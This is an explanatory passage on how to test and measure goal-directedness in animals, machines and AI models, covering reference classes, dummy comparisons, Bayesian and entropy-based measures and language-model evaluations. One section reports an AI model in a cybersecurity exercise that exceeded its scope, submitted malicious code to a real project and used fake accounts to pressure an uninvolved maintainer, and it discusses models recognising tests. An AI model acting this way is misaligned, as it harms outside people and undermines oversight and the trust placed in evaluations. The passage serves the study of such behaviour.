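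Alternatively, nothing may distinguish the successful runs in advance, and moving the food to the right may just raise the chance of a right turn from zero to one half. For a given left turn, there may then be no fact about which way the rat would have gone if the food had been on the right. A modal definition would have to refer to chances, as Braithwaite's does if behaviour is partly random.

### What counts as another instance

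Every method so far compares one trial with others "of the same type", and the tester has to decide what the type is. A tester who chooses "attempts to get the food" assumes what the test is meant to establish. Suppose a rat always turns left, and the food is on the left in ten runs and on the right in ten others, so the rat gets the food in ten of the twenty. A tester who believes the rat is after food might discard the ten failures on the grounds that the rat must have been doing something else, leaving ten successes out of ten.

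Sorting behaviour by movement avoids this but creates the opposite problem. A rat that follows the food makes ten left turns and ten right turns. If these are two types of behaviour, each type occurs with the food on only one side, so neither type shows the rat adjusting to the food's position. The adjustment appears only when the two types are compared. Describing the movements in more detail makes the problem worse, since no two runs put every paw in the same place, and each run would be the only member of its type.

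Laboratories often sort behaviour by its result. In a Skinner box, a cage in which pressing a lever brings food, an automatic counter records the presses. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* criticises this apparatus for keeping no record of how the animal gets to the lever, or of its using a different paw at different times. Grouping the presses together is useful for testing a goal hypothesis, because it puts varied movements in one class without assuming that the animal was aiming at anything. But the counter misses every attempt that falls short of the lever, and it includes presses by a rat that stumbled. It also doesn't record how many occasions the rat had to succeed.

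It is better to define the type by the system and its state before the behaviour begins, which are the *b* and *e* of Braithwaite's definition. For example, "any run by an adult rat released at the entrance after 22 hours without food" includes left turns, right turns and runs in which the rat sits down and washes. Runs count whether or not they succeed, so the goal hypothesis can fail.

The description of the rats' state can still assume part of what the test is meant to find out. "Hungry" does this if it means "inclined to look for food", whereas "22 hours without food" does not. The tester may also have good reasons to exclude some runs, such as those in which the rat was asleep at the entrance. Writing down the grounds for exclusion in advance prevents the tester from excluding runs because they failed.

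The timing of the starting state also matters. For Scheffler's cat, the useful question was what would have made it crouch somewhere else. The tester can't find this out if every trial begins with the cat already crouching at the hole, so the trials have to begin earlier, say when the cat enters the room.

It is harder to decide how much detail to include. Tuesday's rat may have been 22 hours without food, two years old, recovering from a cold and new to the maze. Each added detail makes the matching runs more like Tuesday's but leaves fewer of them. A complete description fits only Tuesday's run, which leaves the tester with a single trial. Braithwaite's method of inferring the variancy by induction has the same difficulty, because past cases support a conclusion about a new case only if they belong to the right class.

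### Boorse's reference classes

Boorse faced a similar choice in his account of normal function. He held that a part functions normally if it contributes at least as much to survival and reproduction as is statistically typical in a reference class. He defined a reference class as the members of one species who share a sex and an age group. Age matters because a month-old baby that cannot walk is typical for its age but not for human beings as a whole.

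Whether a liver counts as abnormal can depend on the reference class. A fifty-year-old man's scarred liver is abnormal compared with those of men his age in general, but may be typical of men his age who have drunk heavily for thirty years. Boorse's choice of species, sex and age excludes the class of heavy drinkers, but critics can ask why these divisions count and others do not. If heavy drinkers are not given their own class because drinking damages the liver, the choice of class relies on a prior judgment about which livers are healthy. This is close to the mistake of the tester who groups together the runs in which the rat was "really trying".

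For Boorse, "normal" partly means typical of the class, so changing the class changes the claim. The claim that a chick would have followed the grain, however, is about that chick, and the class only provides evidence for it. If the tester judges a healthy chick by a class of mostly blind ones, the evidence will be misleading, but the healthy chick would still have followed the grain. Choosing a class of trials is also separate from choosing the range of variation, because the class determines only whose pecks count as evidence.

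So a tester, unlike Boorse, can justify a class by its results. If adding a detail such as age or time since the last meal changes the success rates, that detail belongs in the description of the starting state. If it makes no difference over many trials, the tester has some reason to leave it out, which keeps more runs in the class.

### Copies, resets and tests that a system recognises

Some of these obstacles don't arise with computer programs. A tester can save a program's state, copy it and start every trial from the same point, so no trial affects the next. The copies are more alike than two rats from the same litter. They may still behave differently, because many programs make some choices at random and circumstances may change between runs.

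In 2026, for example, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity exercise with Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos 5. The task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but the model also had access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the intended scope, affecting real people and organisations, in nine of 43 runs. In the most serious case, which AISI (2026) describes in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who had nothing to do with the exercise, into accepting it.

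Researchers at the institute then replayed this run with altered facts, starting from the point where the model was about to submit the code (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). They replaced the record of the model's work so far with a summary, a common way of managing long tasks, and added hints or statements that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. In some replays the model continued the task for up to 50 turns, while a simulator with no internet access supplied realistic responses. In others the researchers asked the model about the maintainer and the scope of the exercise.

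After about four additions on average, the model began answering more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. It still continued the attack in every replay, even with sixteen additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

No rat experiment could start so many trials from so nearly the same point. But the replays varied the information given to the model, and none involved a real maintainer who could be harmed. This matters if a system can recognise a test and behaves differently in one. Copying or resetting such a system doesn't help, because every copy is still being tested. In Holland's terms, being tested is a treatment that all the units have received, so the tester has no untreated trials for comparison.

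Järviniemi and colleagues excluded OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from their replay results because it showed too much awareness of being in a simulation. In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, it wrote in its reasoning in 89 per cent of runs that the responses it was getting were fabricated. Recognising a simulation can also make a system look better than it is. In the same scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, and its successor Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3 per cent. But newer Anthropic models also raised much more often the possibility that they were in an alignment test (one that checks whether a model keeps to what its developers intend), so the researchers could not tell how much of the fall was due to better alignment.

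If a model behaves differently in runs where it mentions being tested, its suspicion may not be the cause, because the suspicion was not assigned at random. A model may be most suspicious in the least realistic scenarios, which may also differ from ordinary work in other ways that affect what it does. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 per cent of runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, 45 per cent of its answers identified an alignment test.

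## Counting successes across conditions

After the trials, the tester turns a list of hits and misses into a score. Suppose the hypothesis is that a small wheeled machine's driving is directed at reaching a lamp. To measure plasticity, the tester starts the machine from twelve points spaced evenly around the lamp, always facing north. To measure persistence, the tester starts it from one place and pushes it off course on the way. Each trial needs a time limit, because a machine wandering at random around a closed room would eventually bump into the lamp.

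A push counts as a disturbance if it would have made the machine miss had the machine not compensated. To find out which pushes qualify, the tester needs a dummy that receives the same pushes but cannot adjust, such as an identical machine with its wheels locked straight ahead. In the plasticity trials, this dummy reaches the lamp only from the point due south, or one time in twelve, and the real machine has to beat that score.

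The dummy should be identical to the machine except that it can't adjust. If the dummy were heavier, the pushes would move it less and it would hit the lamp more often. The machine would then look less persistent than it is.

### The difference and its uncertainty

Suppose the tester gives both machines the same 60 pushes. The real one reaches the lamp 54 times and the dummy 12 times, so their success rates are 90 and 20 per cent, a difference of 70 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how much this difference would typically vary if the tester repeated the experiment, is

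$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times0.1}{60}+\frac{0.2\times0.8}{60}}\approx 0.065$$

or 6.5 points. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 57 to 83 points. (This formula treats the two sets of trials as independent.) Even at the bottom of that interval, the machine does far better than something that cannot steer.

The dummy's 12 hits also show that 12 of the pushes were too weak to count as disturbances. If the real machine reached the lamp in all 12 of those trials, it recovered from 42 of the 48 real disturbances, or 87.5 per cent. Leaving out the 12 trials is fair because the choice depends only on the dummy's results. If all 60 pushes had been that weak, both machines would have scored 60 out of 60, and the real machine's perfect score would not have been evidence of persistence.

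### What sixty successes leave open

Now suppose the machine recovers from 60 real disturbances out of 60. The formula above would put the uncertainty in its success rate at zero, which is wrong, because a machine that sometimes fails can still have a run of 60 successes. If it fails with probability *p* each time, independently of the other trials, the chance of such a run is $(1-p)^{60}$. For a failure rate of 5 per cent, that is about 4.6 per cent. The highest failure rate that the tester cannot rule out at 95 per cent confidence is the solution of

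$$(1-p)^{60}=0.05$$

which is about 4.9 per cent. A handy approximation is to divide three by the number of trials. Getting the limit below 1 per cent takes 299 successes in a row.

The upper limit on the failure rate is much higher for any one condition. If the 60 pushes came from six directions, ten from each, ten successes out of ten from one direction are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 26 per cent for that direction.

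The calculation also covers only conditions like those the tester sampled. If every push was gentler than a kick, the 60 successes put no limit on how often the machine would fail after a kick. No finite number of trials can establish success over a whole range of variation, though trials can show that frequent failure within the sampled range is unlikely.

### Measuring bacteria and a person

An experimenter can't lock an animal's steering, but can sometimes calculate what a creature moving at random would do in its place. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, took this approach. They defined persistence as

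$$P=\frac{G/N-R}{1-R}$$

where *N* is the number of moves, *G* is the number that bring the creature closer to the goal, and *R* is the share of moves that would do so by chance. Random movement scores 0, and a creature whose every move is towards the goal scores 1. Putting in the lamp-seeking machine's success rate for $G/N$ and the dummy's for *R* gives $(0.9-0.2)/(1-0.2)$, which is again 87.5 per cent.

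*R* depends on the surroundings. On an open line, it is one half. In the corner of a grid, every available move may lead closer to the goal, in which case *R* is 1 and persistence is undefined. A move closer to the goal is then uninformative, just as a push is uninformative if the dummy survives it.

Lee and McShea measured plasticity by how much longer a creature's path to the goal becomes as its starting distance grows. They did not test whether it reaches the goal from different starting points, because even a random walker on an open line or plane eventually does. If *S* is the slope of the line relating path length to starting distance, plasticity is $1/S$, so a creature that always goes straight to the goal scores 1.

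They applied both measures to the bacterium *E. coli*, using recordings of bacteria swimming in a channel where the concentration of an attractive chemical rose steadily towards one end. They noted each bacterium's position every half second, which gave about 265,000 moves. They also tested one person, who used a fingertip to search for a heat source hidden under a metal plate. In each of 40 runs, the person moved one step at a time along the lines of a grid, and the researchers moved the source between runs. The person first felt the heat about four grid units (10 cm) from the source on average.

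| | Persistence | Plasticity |
|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* | About 0.04 in most of the channel | 0.71 and 0.50, for two finishing lines |
| Person | 0.39 to 0.48 between one and four units from the source; 0.09 to 0.26 between four and twelve | 0.18 |

A persistence of 0.04 means that 52 per cent of moves were towards the higher concentration. Sixty moves are too few to distinguish this from chance.

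The person scored above zero even when too far away to feel the heat. Lee and McShea explain that the person could see the edges of the plate and tended to move away from them into unexplored areas. A random mover was therefore too weak a comparison. A better comparison would be the same person searching a cold plate, scored as if there were a heat source at some arbitrary point.

The grid also lowered the person's plasticity score, though this accounts for only a small part of the gap. Lee and McShea measured starting distance in a straight line but path length in steps. A source three squares across and four up is five units away but takes seven steps to reach, so even someone who knew where it was would score less than 1.

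Lee and McShea note that the bacteria had low persistence and high plasticity while the person had the reverse, and they suggest that goal-directedness has at least two partly independent components. The evidence for this is weak. They warn against comparing the two species' scores because the experiments were so different, and the bacteria's plasticity was calculated only from those that reached the finishing line while the camera was following them. A walker on a line that takes equal, independent steps, 52 per cent of them forward, gains an average of four steps in every hundred. It therefore needs about 25 steps for each step of distance, and its plasticity, calculated from average path lengths, would also be 0.04. Leaving out the other bacteria probably explains much of the gap between 0.04 and scores of 0.50 and 0.71.

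Lee and McShea intended both measures for systems that people already agree are goal-directed, not for identifying which things have goals. A boulder falling off a cliff would have a persistence of 1, because it gets closer to the ground at every moment. Lee and McShea took persistence to be the tendency to move towards the goal from any point, however the creature got there, so they didn't push the bacteria off course.

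They suggested several uses for the measures, such as comparing related species of migrating birds or successive generations of floor-sweeping robots. McShea and Babcock later cited the study among works on field theory. This is McShea's view that goal-directed things move within a larger structure, such as a chemical gradient, that directs them.

### What proportion is enough?

A definition that requires success in every condition would exclude the lamp-seeking machine, which failed in 6 of its 60 trials, and most animals. Philosophers have faced the same problem with dispositions such as fragility. Manley and Wasserman (2008), in *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, offered a solution that Tugby counts among the more promising. On their account, a glass is disposed to break when dropped if it would break in "some suitable proportion" of the cases in which it is dropped. Each case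 is a scenario specified in enough detail to settle everything that could affect whether the glass breaks.

Their examples show why one conditional is not enough. A sturdy concrete block might have a weak spot, so that it shatters if it lands on one corner at exactly the right angle, but it is still not fragile. A crystal glass that survives one particular kind of fall is still fragile. Similarly, a chick with a small blind spot can be pecking at the grain even though it would miss a grain lying in that spot.

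In *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, Vetter asks what the proportion is supposed to be suitable for. A typical fragile thing might break in 70 per cent or more of the cases in which someone drops it. In one of Manley and Wasserman's examples, a man is disposed to become violent in the evening if he does so on about a third of evenings. If fragility is a disposition to break in any situation at all, a glass may break in fewer than 1 per cent of cases, because in most of them it is sitting safely in a cupboard. If almost any proportion can be suitable, the word "suitable" adds very little.

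Vetter prefers to count every situation and to call a thing fragile if it breaks in even a small proportion of them, which is close to requiring only a real possibility of breaking. She notes that fragile things would still break in a larger share of situations than sturdy ones. This is a reason to compare a system with a dummy rather than set a minimum success rate. Counting all the hours that the lamp-seeking machine spends switched off would reduce its success rate to almost nothing, but the dummy's rate would fall by the same factor, so the machine would still succeed four and a half times as often as the dummy.

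Chance causes another difficulty. Suppose a glass has a 1 per cent chance of surviving any fall, whatever the height or angle. On the standard reading, "it would break" means that it breaks in all the closest possible situations of that kind, so there may be no kind of fall in which it *would* break. Vetter responds by treating each case as a complete course of events, including how chance turned out. Counting trials already works this way, since each trial is a complete course of events that ends in a hit or a miss.

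### How the cases are weighted

A proportion also depends on how much weight each case gets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) notes that comparing proportions requires a non-arbitrary way to measure infinite sets of cases, most of which have the same number of members. For example, there are infinitely many grain positions between 10° left and 10° right, exactly as many as between 30° left and 30° right.

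Even when the cases are evenly spaced, the proportion of successes can depend on which quantity is used to space them. Vetter (2013), in *Multi-track dispositions*, imagines a vase that breaks when struck with a force of 5 newtons or more. If the blows are evenly spaced by force from 0 to 10 newtons, the vase breaks in half of them. But suppose the force of a blow is proportional to the hammer's speed. The energy then grows with the square of the force, so a 5-newton blow has a quarter of the energy of a 10-newton one. If the blows are evenly spaced by energy over the same range, the vase breaks in three quarters of them.

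The lamp-seeking machine's results can also give different success rates, depending on how the light and hard pushes are weighted. Suppose 30 of the 60 pushes were light and 30 were hard. The machine reached the lamp after all 30 light pushes and 24 of the hard ones, while the dummy reached it after 12 light pushes and none of the hard ones. The table applies three weightings.

| Share of light and hard pushes | Machine | Dummy | Difference |
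|---|---|---|---|
| 50% light, 50% hard (as tested) | 90% | 20% | 70 points |
| 90% light, 10% hard | 98% | 36% | 62 points |
| 10% light, 90% hard | 82% | 4% | 78 points |

When most pushes are light, the machine succeeds more often but has a smaller advantage over the dummy, because the dummy is more likely to succeed by chance. A tester who reported only the success rate could make the machine look better by pushing it more gently.

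The right weighting depends on the question. A prediction for a particular workshop should weight light and hard pushes by how often they occur there, just as the hungry rat's chance of reaching the food depended on its laboratory. A claim about a range of variation doesn't specify these frequencies, so the tester has to choose the weights and state them. Some conclusions don't depend on the weights. In these trials the machine beat the dummy by 60 points after light pushes and by 80 after hard ones, so any weighting of the two gives a difference between 60 and 80 points. If the tester publishes the results for each condition separately, readers can check this and apply their own weights.

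## Comparing the goal hypothesis with other explanations

The dummy with locked wheels represents one rival explanation, that the machine cannot adjust at all. Other rivals may predict as many successes as the goal hypothesis does, in which case the success rate cannot distinguish between them. Suppose two mice each make 20 runs from a point between a left arm and a right arm, with cheese in one arm, and both get the cheese 18 times. The goal hypothesis is that the mouse goes to the cheese, and a rival is that it always turns left. Both hypotheses allow a 10 per cent chance of error on each run.

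| | First mouse | Second mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with cheese on the left / right | 10 / 10 | 18 / 2 |
| Left turns | 12 | 20 |
| Runs that fit "goes to the cheese" | 18 | 18 |
| Runs that fit "always turns left" | 12 | 20 |
| Odds between the hypotheses | About 530,000 to 1 for the cheese | 81 to 1 for turning left |

Each run that fits only one of the two hypotheses multiplies the odds in favour of that hypothesis by 0.9/0.1, or nine. "Goes to the cheese" fits six more of the first mouse's runs than "always turns left" does, so the odds shift towards it by a factor of 9⁶, or about 530,000. "Always turns left" fits two more of the second mouse's runs, so the odds shift towards it by a factor of 9², or 81. The mice have the same success rate, but they are almost certainly doing different things.

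Since 2018, AI researchers have built several measures on comparisons of this kind. They differ mainly in which rival they set against the goal.

### Agents against devices

The earliest of these measures gives the probability that a system is better described as pursuing a goal than as following a fixed rule. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, took the idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we predict some things from their physical workings and others by treating them as rational agents. A "device" description states what the system does in response to each input. An "agent" description states a goal and assumes that the system pursues it well, apart from some errors. If the two start out equally probable, Bayes' rule gives

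$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{behaviour})=\frac{P(\text{behaviour}\mid\text{agent})}{P(\text{behaviour}\mid\text{agent})+P(\text{behaviour}\mid\text{device})}$$

Each probability on the right is an average over many specific hypotheses, such as different goals and different error rates, which penalises flexible explanations. With the error rate set at 10 per cent, which happens to match the data exactly, "goes to the cheese" is favoured over coin-flipping by about 1,600 to 1 for the first mouse. If every error rate from 0 to 100 per cent starts out equally likely, the odds drop to about 260 to 1.

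Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle moving around a small walled grid with four coloured balloons, which were the possible goals. Modelled as a device, the triangle chose its next move based on its last move and whatever was in front of it, which allows about 280 trillion different error-free rules.

| What the triangle did | Better description | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
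| Turned whenever it met a wall | Device | Over 30 million to 1 |
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The last row needs care because the method only ranks the explanations on the list, and the best of them may still be poor. Any particular series of 100 random moves has a probability of $(1/4)^{100}$, about 20 times the probability of the triangle's path under the device description. A third hypothesis, "it moves at random", would therefore have scored higher than both of the others.

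The result depends as much on which goals are considered as on which rival explanations are. In another run, the triangle set off towards one balloon and then turned towards a different one. If an agent must keep a single goal throughout, the odds favour the device description by about a trillion to one. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals occasionally, the odds favoured the agent description by hundreds of trillions to one.

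The odds also depend on how much an observer favours short descriptions. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. A device description of AlphaGo, the program that beat leading human players at the board game go, would need a huge list of numbers to specify its network, whereas "it wants to win" is short.

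### Changing what an action does

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a modal definition of an agent as a system that would change its policy, the rule that says what to do in each situation, if its actions affected the world differently. Orseau's method, in contrast, considers only what a system actually does. The paper argues against that method with the example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. Judged only by its actual effect, the rock is perfect for stopping the water, but it would not grow if the pipe were wider.

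Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves the way it chose only 75 per cent of the time and slips the other way the rest of the time. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90 per cent. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70 per cent. If it chooses left, the probability is 30 per cent. The experimenter can alter the ice, the cheese or both. The table adds two rival explanations to the hypothesis that the mouse is after the cheese.

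| Moves the way it chose | Cheese on the right | Choice that gets the cheese 70% of the time | Rival that ignores the ice | Rival that always chooses right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | Right | Right | Right |
| 75% | 10% | Left | Left | Right |
| 25% | 90% | Left | Right | Right |
| 25% | 10% | Right | Left | Right |

Moving the cheese distinguishes a goal-directed system from one that always chooses right, but only changing the ice distinguishes it from one that heads for the more likely side regardless of what its choice will do.

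Two further interventions show what the adjustment is for. First, the experimenter makes the mouse's chance of cheese the same in every square. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. Second, the experimenter makes the mouse's movement independent of its choice. If the mouse then stops responding to the cheese's location, its earlier responses depended on what its choices could bring about. Kenton and colleagues proved that a full set of such interventions correctly identifies every decision and every goal, given several assumptions, including that agents always choose the best policy available.

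The mouse has to know about each change, so the experimenter leaves the change in place over many runs and records what the mouse does once it has stopped learning. A change made during a single run without the mouse's knowledge is a different test. The rat trained to press a lever for food would adjust to a chain used throughout training, but probably not to one introduced a minute before the press.

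Boorse's conditional says that the chick's action would have changed as the goal required. A chick can meet it with one fixed rule, "point the head at the grain", because that rule gives a different action for each position of the grain. Kenton's definition requires that the rule itself can change. Suppose the chick wears goggles that make everything appear 10° too far to the right. If it keeps missing by 10° however long it wears them, it fails Kenton's test, even though it follows the grain across the whole range without them. Boorse's conditional also requires the change to be the right one, whereas Kenton's procedure detects any change in the policy and relies on the assumption about best policies to rule out systems that change in useless ways.

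This makes Kenton's definition stricter about simple mechanisms. If someone replaces a heater with a cooler, the thermostat still switches the cooler on when the room is cold, so the thermostat is not an agent. Its designers would have wired it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat and its design process together do count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues draw the same conclusion about programs that stop learning after training. The CoinRun program that ran past the coin would not be an agent by itself, but the training process would be, since it produces different programs when the coins are elsewhere.

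An account of goals that requires learning may not help someone predict what a finished program will do. The program can still steer around obstacles towards the end of the level, and Boorse's conditional describes that behaviour without requiring further learning.

### How much better than chance?

Kenton's procedure gives a yes-or-no answer. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) wanted to measure goal-directedness by degree. They also objected that the same system can pass or fail Kenton's procedure depending on which variables the experimenter labels as "mechanisms", such as the slipperiness of the ice. They instead measure how much assuming a goal improves predictions of a system's choices, compared with assuming that it chooses at random.

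A goal alone does not say how often the system will err. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of success that the system could achieve. For each level, they take the most random way of behaving that achieves it, so that the prediction assumes nothing beyond the goal and the level of success. Randomness here means entropy, a standard measure of unpredictability, which is why they call the result maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. Let $U$ be the goal, $\pi$ the system's actual policy and $M_U$ the set of these most-random policies. If decision $D$ has $n_D$ options and the system faces situation $s_D$, then

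$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{m\in M_U}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_D\left(\log m(D\mid s_D)-\log\frac{1}{n_D}\right)\right]$$

The first logarithm measures how well the goal predicts the choice, and the second measures how well random guessing predicts it. $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over what the system actually does. With logarithms to base 2, the score is in bits, and each bit doubles the odds in favour of the goal.

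Take a mouse with a single choice between left and right, where the cheese is equally likely to be on either side. The mouse sees the cheese and goes to it 90 per cent of the time. Each policy in $M_U$ says that the mouse goes to the cheese with some probability $q$, whichever side it is on. The score is the highest value of

$$0.9\log_2 q+0.1\log_2(1-q)+1$$

which occurs at $q=0.9$. The first term is then −0.14 and the second −0.33, so the mouse scores about 0.53 bits.

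| How often the mouse takes the cheese side | Score in bits |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 90% | 0.53 |
| 80% | 0.28 |
| 60% | 0.03 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 10% | 0.53 |

In the bottom row, a mouse that avoids the cheese scores as high as one that seeks it, because either behavior is unlikely to arise by chance. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could make the score negative for systems that do worse than chance.

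Scores add up over decisions, so even a slight tendency can produce strong evidence. The *E. coli* bacteria that made 52 per cent of their moves towards the attractive chemical would score only about 0.001 bits per move. Over 265,000 moves that adds up to roughly 300 bits, though the true figure is smaller because successive moves are not independent. This is evidence only against random movement, since a weak current in the channel could also have produced the 52 per cent.

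The score also depends on the conditions in which the system acts. If the cheese is on the left in 90 per cent of runs, a mouse that always turns left gets it 90 per cent of the time and scores 0.53 bits without looking at it. If the cheese is equally often on each side, the same mouse scores zero. MacDermott and colleagues recognise that a goal may predict behaviour in some conditions but not others, and suggest measuring the score after interventions like Kenton's. This step is essential for a modal account, because its claim that a system has a goal includes the range of conditions over which the claim holds.

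The researchers tried the measure on programs crossing a small grid beside a cliff, in a wind that sometimes blew them towards the edge. As the target widened from one square to three, the score of the best program for that target fell from 37.8 to 16.8 nats (about 1.4 bits each), then rose slightly to 18.9 for four squares. A wider target is easier to hit, so hitting it is weaker evidence of aiming. When an algorithm searched for the goal that best predicted the program's moves, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The program kept going to the nearest part of the target, and a goal covering only that part predicted its route better than the full target did.

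The measure needs a list of outcomes that leaves out the system's own actions, because otherwise the goal "do exactly what it does" would predict any system perfectly. Even with such a list, the measure cannot always tell a means from an end. MacDermott and colleagues proved that if a decision affects an outcome only through some intermediate state, the system scores at least as high for the intermediate state as for the outcome. On the icy floor, the mouse would score at least as high for reaching a particular square as for getting the cheese. Kenton's intervention, which makes every square equally good for getting the cheese, can distinguish these two goals.

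*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) proposes another measure, which does not require anyone to name a goal. It compares how likely a policy is under two ways of generating policies. One picks a policy at random, and the other picks a goal at random and then finds a nearly optimal policy for it. A high score suggests that a system has some goal but does not identify the goal. Xu and Rivera trained a program to tell the two kinds of policy apart in artificial worlds with ten states and four actions. The most useful clue was whether the policy ever chose an action that left the system where it was, which random policies did more often.

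### Separating ability from its use

A mouse with a poor sense of smell will score low on MacDermott's measure however much it wants the cheese. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore first measured what a system could do and then asked how much of that ability it used. Let $A$ be its actual average result, $B$ the average result of acting at random, and $C$ the result it would get by using its ability fully. Their score is

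$$\frac{A-B}{C-B}$$

This has the same form as Lee and McShea's measure of persistence, with perfect performance replaced by the best that this system could manage.

Their tests used a simulated world with three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, a language model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading was typically off by about 10 per cent, so a careful model would average several readings. With four blocks, the average tower is 15 cm high if the two blocks are chosen at random and 17 cm if they are the tallest two. Suppose a model measures well enough to average 16.8 cm but averages only 16.2 cm. It scores 0.67, because it achieves 1.2 cm of the 1.8 cm it could have gained over random choice.

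To estimate $C$, the researchers tested each model on the component jobs separately. They asked it to find the height of one block and recorded its errors. A simulation then added errors of that size to the real heights, chose the two blocks that seemed tallest and calculated the height of the resulting tower. Three other tasks required the model to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In the first, the researchers gave the model the heights and it only had to name the best division. In the second, it also had to build the towers, while the simulation replaced 20 per cent of its actions with random ones and sometimes inserted irrelevant text from Wikipedia. The third combined measuring, planning and building.

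Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, all released by early 2025, running 30 trials for each combination of task and number of blocks. Most models did not use their full ability on every task, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking any.

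The scores differed from plain success rates. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified pair of towers, but did no better than the other models when it also had to work out which towers to build, so its score was lower than theirs. On the same task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash made mistakes but scored very high, because they built as well as they had when they only had to build. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which is some evidence that the score reflects a property of the model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but it still did much worse than its ability allowed.

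Long conversations can make language models less accurate, which would also lower their results on the larger tasks. To check this, the researchers led the Gemini models through the component jobs one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better than when they had to organise the task themselves, so conversation length did not fully explain the lower results.

The score is reliable only if the component jobs draw out a model's full ability. If a model is careless on those jobs too, $C$ will be too low and the score too high. A low score is also hard to interpret, because developers may have trained the model to keep answers short or finish quickly. Such a model could be strongly directed at finishing and only weakly at building a tall tower. The test measures only how far the model pursues the goal in its instructions.

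Later work tried to separate a lack of ability from a lack of goal by looking inside the system. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B navigate fully visible grids of 7 to 15 squares a side. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference to the model's results. This counts against rival explanations, such as a preference for moving right. But when the researchers added a useless key, the model picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key.

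Arghal and colleagues then trained a separate program to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The reconstruction was blurry, but usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions. On average, 58 per cent of the model's wrong moves would have been right if the reconstructed grid had been the real one. The researchers conclude that many failures came from the model's inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

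The 58 per cent figure is weaker evidence for this if wrong moves often fit a slightly wrong map by luck. On an open grid with the goal up and to the right, two of the four possible moves are correct, so lucky matches should be common. In a maze, usually only one move is correct, so they should be rarer. The figure was 88 per cent on fairly open grids and 37 per cent in the most maze-like ones, so luck may account for part of it. The model's moves also fitted the real grid at least as well as the reconstructed one in most conditions. Comparing the wrong moves with a map whose goal has been shifted in a random direction would help estimate how many matches are due to luck.

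### Cases where the measures seem to fail

Rajcic and Søgaard raise several technical objections to these measures, particularly MacDermott's. In a maze without cheese, wandering is as good a way of getting cheese as any other, so they conclude that the definition, unless qualified, makes everything goal-directed towards whatever it cannot influence.

MacDermott's formula gives the opposite result. If nothing the mouse does changes its chance of getting cheese, only one level of success is possible, and the most random way of achieving it is to move at random. $M_U$ then contains only random movement, and every mouse scores zero. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest possible score in that maze, so it does not prove that the mouse lacks the goal. They are right, but the formula measures evidence, and a maze without cheese provides none. The tester can get some by putting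 the cheese back. On a modal account, the mouse may have the goal even while the cheese is missing, because having the goal depends on what the mouse would do if there were cheese.

The same calculation resolves their example of a stone that craves cheese but cannot move. Everitt's score, by contrast, is undefined for the stone. The best the stone could do is no better than chance, so $C$ equals $B$ and the score is zero divided by zero. Lee and McShea's persistence is also sometimes undefined.

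If a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, the mouse scores zero for the goal of being swallowed, because all policies lead to the black hole equally often and $M_U$ again contains only random movement. Rajcic and Søgaard say that the verdict may depend on how one draws the causal diagram, but the score is zero with or without an arrow from the mouse's choice to its fate. Without the arrow, MacDermott's theorem about systems without influence applies. Someone could draw the arrow because the choice affects which square the mouse passes through on the way. The score could change only for a different goal, such as reaching the black hole as soon as possible when one route is shorter. To find out whether the mouse wants to be swallowed, the tester has to give it a way to escape.

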